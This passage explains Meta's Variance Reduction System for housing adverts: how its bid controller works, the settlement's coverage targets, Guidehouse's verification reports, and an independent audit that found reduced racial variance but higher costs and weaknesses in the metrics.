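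The controller can either raise the bid or leave it unchanged. To raise the bid, it multiplies it by a fixed number large enough to have put a housing advert first in about 40% of past auctions. In the landlord example, a multiplier of 1.5 would increase the advert's value for a woman from 0.30 to 0.40, which is higher than the competitor's 0.35. In another version of VRS, the controller lowers the bid instead of leaving it unchanged.

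VRS receives a reward after each episode of k impressions. The reward is the number of those impressions that went to underserved groups minus the number that went to overserved groups. If women have received too few impressions, and the next 15 go to nine women and six men, the reward is +3. Meta has not disclosed k, but its technical paper uses 15 as an example. With k = 15, VRS has 1,000 episodes to correct the gap for an advert with 15,000 impressions, but only ten for one with 150.

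The controller has to learn from these totals which individual decisions were right. During training, a neural network gives each viewer in an episode a score, and the software adjusts the network so that the scores add up to the episode's reward. Viewers get positive scores if their kind of activity is common in high-reward episodes. After training, the controller raises the bid for viewers with positive scores. This works only if the activity summaries contain some information about sex and race, and Meta acknowledges that some correlation is likely.

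Meta trained the controller offline, in a simulator that replayed recorded auctions with random bid adjustments. Timmaraju and colleagues compare the task to a contextual bandit, because changing a bid does not affect who appears next and the measured gap stays the same until the episode ends. The controller therefore just chooses the action with the highest predicted reward, so the success or failure of VRS is little evidence about methods that plan for long-term effects. The reward leaves out the advertiser's costs and the number of different people who see the advert.

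Separate controllers handle sex and race, and VRS raises the bid only if both vote to do so. Suppose an advert has reached too few women and too few Black people. VRS would raise the bid for a Black woman, but for a white woman or a Black man the votes would tie, which counts as no adjustment. In the version that lowers bids, a tie apparently lowers the bid, so the advert would become less likely to reach people in only one of the underserved groups.

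### Estimated race and added noise

Meta does not record users' race, so it estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which draws on census data. Errors in these estimates, like those in lenders' estimates, can make a gap look smaller than it is.

VRS also adds random noise to its counts so that they reveal little about any individual, a technique called *differential privacy*. Each batch of impressions gets new noise, and the errors partly cancel as batches accumulate. If the noise had a standard deviation of 3 impressions in a batch of 15, it would be 20% of the count after one batch but 2% after 100. The counts are therefore proportionally much less accurate for adverts with few impressions. Imana and colleagues criticise Meta for not disclosing how much noise it adds or exactly what threat the noise protects against.

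Timmaraju and colleagues tested two versions of VRS in the simulator and in a two-week trial on Meta's platforms. The table shows how much each version reduced the share of ads with a variance above 10%.

| Version | Sex, simulator | Sex, live trial | Race, simulator | Race, live trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises bids only | 84% | 54% | 51% | 30% |
| Raises and lowers bids | 92% | 76% | 68% | 54% |

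Both versions did worse in the live trial than in simulation, partly because the simulator does not reproduce real auctions exactly. Lowering bids helped in every case, but it reduces variance by taking impressions away from some people, so it is important to check whether others receive more.

### The targets and the official reviewer

Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets for *coverage*, the share of housing adverts whose variance is within a limit. The targets are below 100%, and chance alone would make the stricter ones hard to meet for adverts with few impressions. If an unbiased system split 300 independent impressions between men and women at random, the variance would exceed 5% about 8% of the time.

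The reviewer was Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for May to August 2024:

| Limit on variance | Target, at least 300 impressions | Achieved | Target, more than 1,000 impressions | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
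| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target. The margins had been narrower in the period that began in September 2023, when Guidehouse reported 81.3% coverage for race at the 10% limit, against the target of 80.1%.

Guidehouse recalculated the 2024 figures from totals that Meta supplied for each advert and got the same results. It also tested Meta's calculation process on artificial data. It found that the noise and the probability threshold for assigning race could both affect coverage. Some audience samples were also smaller than Meta had requested, and the calculations left out some impressions. Guidehouse concluded that none of this changed the verdict for the period.

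Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse could do little to check whether Meta's totals were accurate, because it had no access to the underlying data and ran no ads of its own. It also received no information about what advertisers paid.

### An audit with $20 adverts

Imana and colleagues tested what VRS does in practice by running their own adverts. They ran two copies of each advert and declared one as a housing advert, so that VRS applied only to that copy. Leaving a real housing advert undeclared would have broken Meta's rules, so they used adverts for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Delivery was likely to favour Black women for the hair advert and white men for the golf advert, which would make any correction easier to see.

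Each copy had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours. The six adverts were each tested for both sex and race on three audiences, which made 36 pairs. Every audience came from North Carolina's voter records and contained 7,500 each of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta does not tell advertisers the race of viewers, so for the race tests the researchers took Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from others. They could then use Meta's report on where the advert appeared to work out how many impressions went to each race.

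The two copies in a pair went to different audiences so that they would not compete with each other. Differences between those audiences, or in other companies' bids for them, could affect the result for any single pair. Repeating each test on three audiences reduces this problem but does not remove it.

The researchers also had to estimate the eligible ratio, since only Meta has the data to calculate it. They used the average delivery ratio across all the adverts with VRS, which was 42% Black and 58% white, and 45% men and 55% women. This is partly circular, because if the true eligible ratio for Black users had been 50% and VRS had consistently delivered 42%, the estimate would have hidden the error. Such a large error is unlikely, though, because when Meta matched the voter lists to accounts, about 43% of the matched people were Black and 45% were men.

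Without VRS, variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs that tested race. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was already below 5% without VRS in 15 of the 18 pairs that tested sex, so there was less to correct. These results support Meta's and Guidehouse's reports that VRS reduces variance in housing adverts.

But the adverts with VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per person reached. The two results are largely the same because the budget was fixed. If $20 reaches 902 people instead of 1,000, the cost per person rises by 11%. Meta says in its technical paper that the adjustments do not necessarily change what advertisers pay, but in this audit the same budget reached fewer people. The audit covers only small adverts that ran for one day, so the effect on large campaigns could differ.

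### Employment and credit adverts

Meta voluntarily extended VRS to American employment and credit adverts in October 2023. Austin (2023), Meta's vice president of civil rights, announced the extension in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* and called it another important step towards fairness. The settlement's targets do not apply to these adverts.

Imana and colleagues tested the extension by declaring the hair advert as housing, employment or credit, again on three audiences.

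| How the advert was declared | Share of impressions to Black users |
|---|---|
| Not declared | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The variance for employment and credit stayed above 10%, close to the result without VRS. This test used only one advert, so it cannot show how VRS performs for employment and credit adverts in general. It does show that announcing that VRS covers a type of advert does not guarantee a similar correction.

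The test also helps interpret the main audit. Declaring an advert as housing may affect its delivery in ways other than through VRS, because Meta's technical paper describes removing features linked to protected characteristics from the models that deliver housing, employment and credit adverts. If that removal alone had corrected the audience, the employment and credit adverts should have changed as much as the housing adverts. Removing these features could still explain some of the increase in cost, since a model with less information may be worse at finding people who will click.

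### Meeting the targets without helping anyone

Imana and colleagues make three criticisms of the settlement's targets, which Ebadolahi repeats in an explainer based on their work. The most basic is that variance is based on impressions instead of people. If 100 men each see an advert once and one woman sees it 100 times, each group has 100 impressions. With an eligible ratio of 50%, the variance is zero, even though only one woman saw the advert. The researchers recommend measuring *reach*, the number of different people who see the advert.

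Coverage also gives every advert equal weight, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. The 81% target for race allows Meta to leave 19% of adverts uncorrected, and the settlement does not specify which. To estimate how much this matters, Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political adverts from 2024 with 1.3 billion impressions. Leaving out a random 19% of adverts would exclude about 19% of impressions, but leaving out the 19% with the most impressions would exclude 79%. Under the 61% target for the 5% limit, Meta could exclude 90% of impressions by leaving out the most-viewed adverts.

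There is no evidence that Meta has done this. VRS should work better on large adverts because it has more chances to correct them, and Guidehouse found higher coverage among adverts with more than 1,000 impressions. But that group ranges from modest to very large adverts, so poor results for the largest could go unnoticed. The researchers suggest setting separate coverage targets for adverts of different sizes.

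The targets also permit levelling down. If an advert has 600 impressions among men and 400 among women, and the eligible ratio is 50%, cutting men's impressions to 400 reduces the variance from 10% to zero without showing the advert to any more women. In the published results, which were corrected for an error in the figures for men, four of the hair advert's six pairs had lower reach in both of the groups compared. A rule that total impressions must not fall would prevent VRS from closing a gap by showing an advert less often.

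The formula has two further weaknesses. It measures sex and race separately, so it can miss the exclusion of a group defined by both. Suppose Black women, Black men, white women and white men each make up a quarter of the eligible impressions, and an advert goes only to Black men and white women, in equal numbers. The variance is zero for both sex and race, although no Black women or white men see the advert. An advert can also exclude a small group entirely and stay within the 10% limit. If 8% of eligible impressions belong to Hispanic users and an advert gives them none, while the other groups share the extra impressions, the variance is only 8%.

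The parties disagree more about whether VRS is enough than about what it does. The Justice Department concluded that VRS would substantially reduce the differences between eligible and actual audiences, and the evidence supports that conclusion for housing ads. Ebadolahi argues that a fair system should also reach more people, cover other opportunities such as education and health care, and protect people from discrimination on grounds such as disability and national origin.

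Meta raises a different problem with the baseline. If members of one group are less interested in a certain kind of job, showing it to everyone equally may displace adverts those members would find more useful. Ebadolahi proposes asking people which opportunities they want to see instead of relying on the platform's predictions. That would distinguish a real lack of interest from a mistaken prediction, but people may not ask for opportunities they have never considered.

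### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tested a simpler approach, splitting a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign that used VRS. Across 36 comparisons, splitting the budget usually reached more people in every group and reduced the cost per person, so reaching a balanced audience does not require VRS's higher costs. One likely reason is that the auction can still direct ads to the people most likely to click within each group.

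Equal budgets can buy unequal numbers of impressions. If 1,000 impressions cost $15 for men and $20 for women, $5 for each group buys 333 impressions for men and 250 for women, a split of 57% to 43%. The method also becomes unwieldy with more groups. Two sexes and the four race categories in VRS would need eight campaigns, and adding five age bands would increase that to 40, each with a budget of 50 cents.

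Budget splitting had an important advantage in the comparison because the voter records contained each person's race, which most advertisers don't have. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split budgets for advertisers using estimated race, but Meta would then have to assign individuals to racial groups, which it designed VRS to avoid. Setting a separate budget for each race could also carry the same legal risk as separate lending cut-offs. The researchers present the method as evidence that better trade-offs exist, not as a finished solution.

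### After court oversight ended

The settlement lasted four years, and court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. There is no known public record of an extension, or of Meta keeping VRS or switching it off after that date, though the court's docket may contain more information. As of July 2026, Meta had not updated its announcement of VRS since December 2023, when it promised to post the reviewer's future reports there. Meta's blog page describing the system was still online in August 2026, but that does not show that the system was still running.

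There is also little record of its last two years under the settlement. The U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case lists five reports from Guidehouse, the latest covering May to August 2024. Later reports may exist, because the settlement required one every four months and the department last updated the page in January 2025.

While the settlement was in force, it barred the Justice Department from suing Meta again over the same kinds of allegations. That protection has ended, but a new federal case based only on unequal outcomes seems unlikely while the government is abandoning disparate-impact claims.

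Anyone who can buy adverts on Meta's platforms could repeat much of the audit, which used 36 pairs of adverts with a combined budget of $1,440. If declaring an advert as housing no longer changed the racial mix of its audience, that would be strong evidence that VRS had stopped correcting housing adverts.
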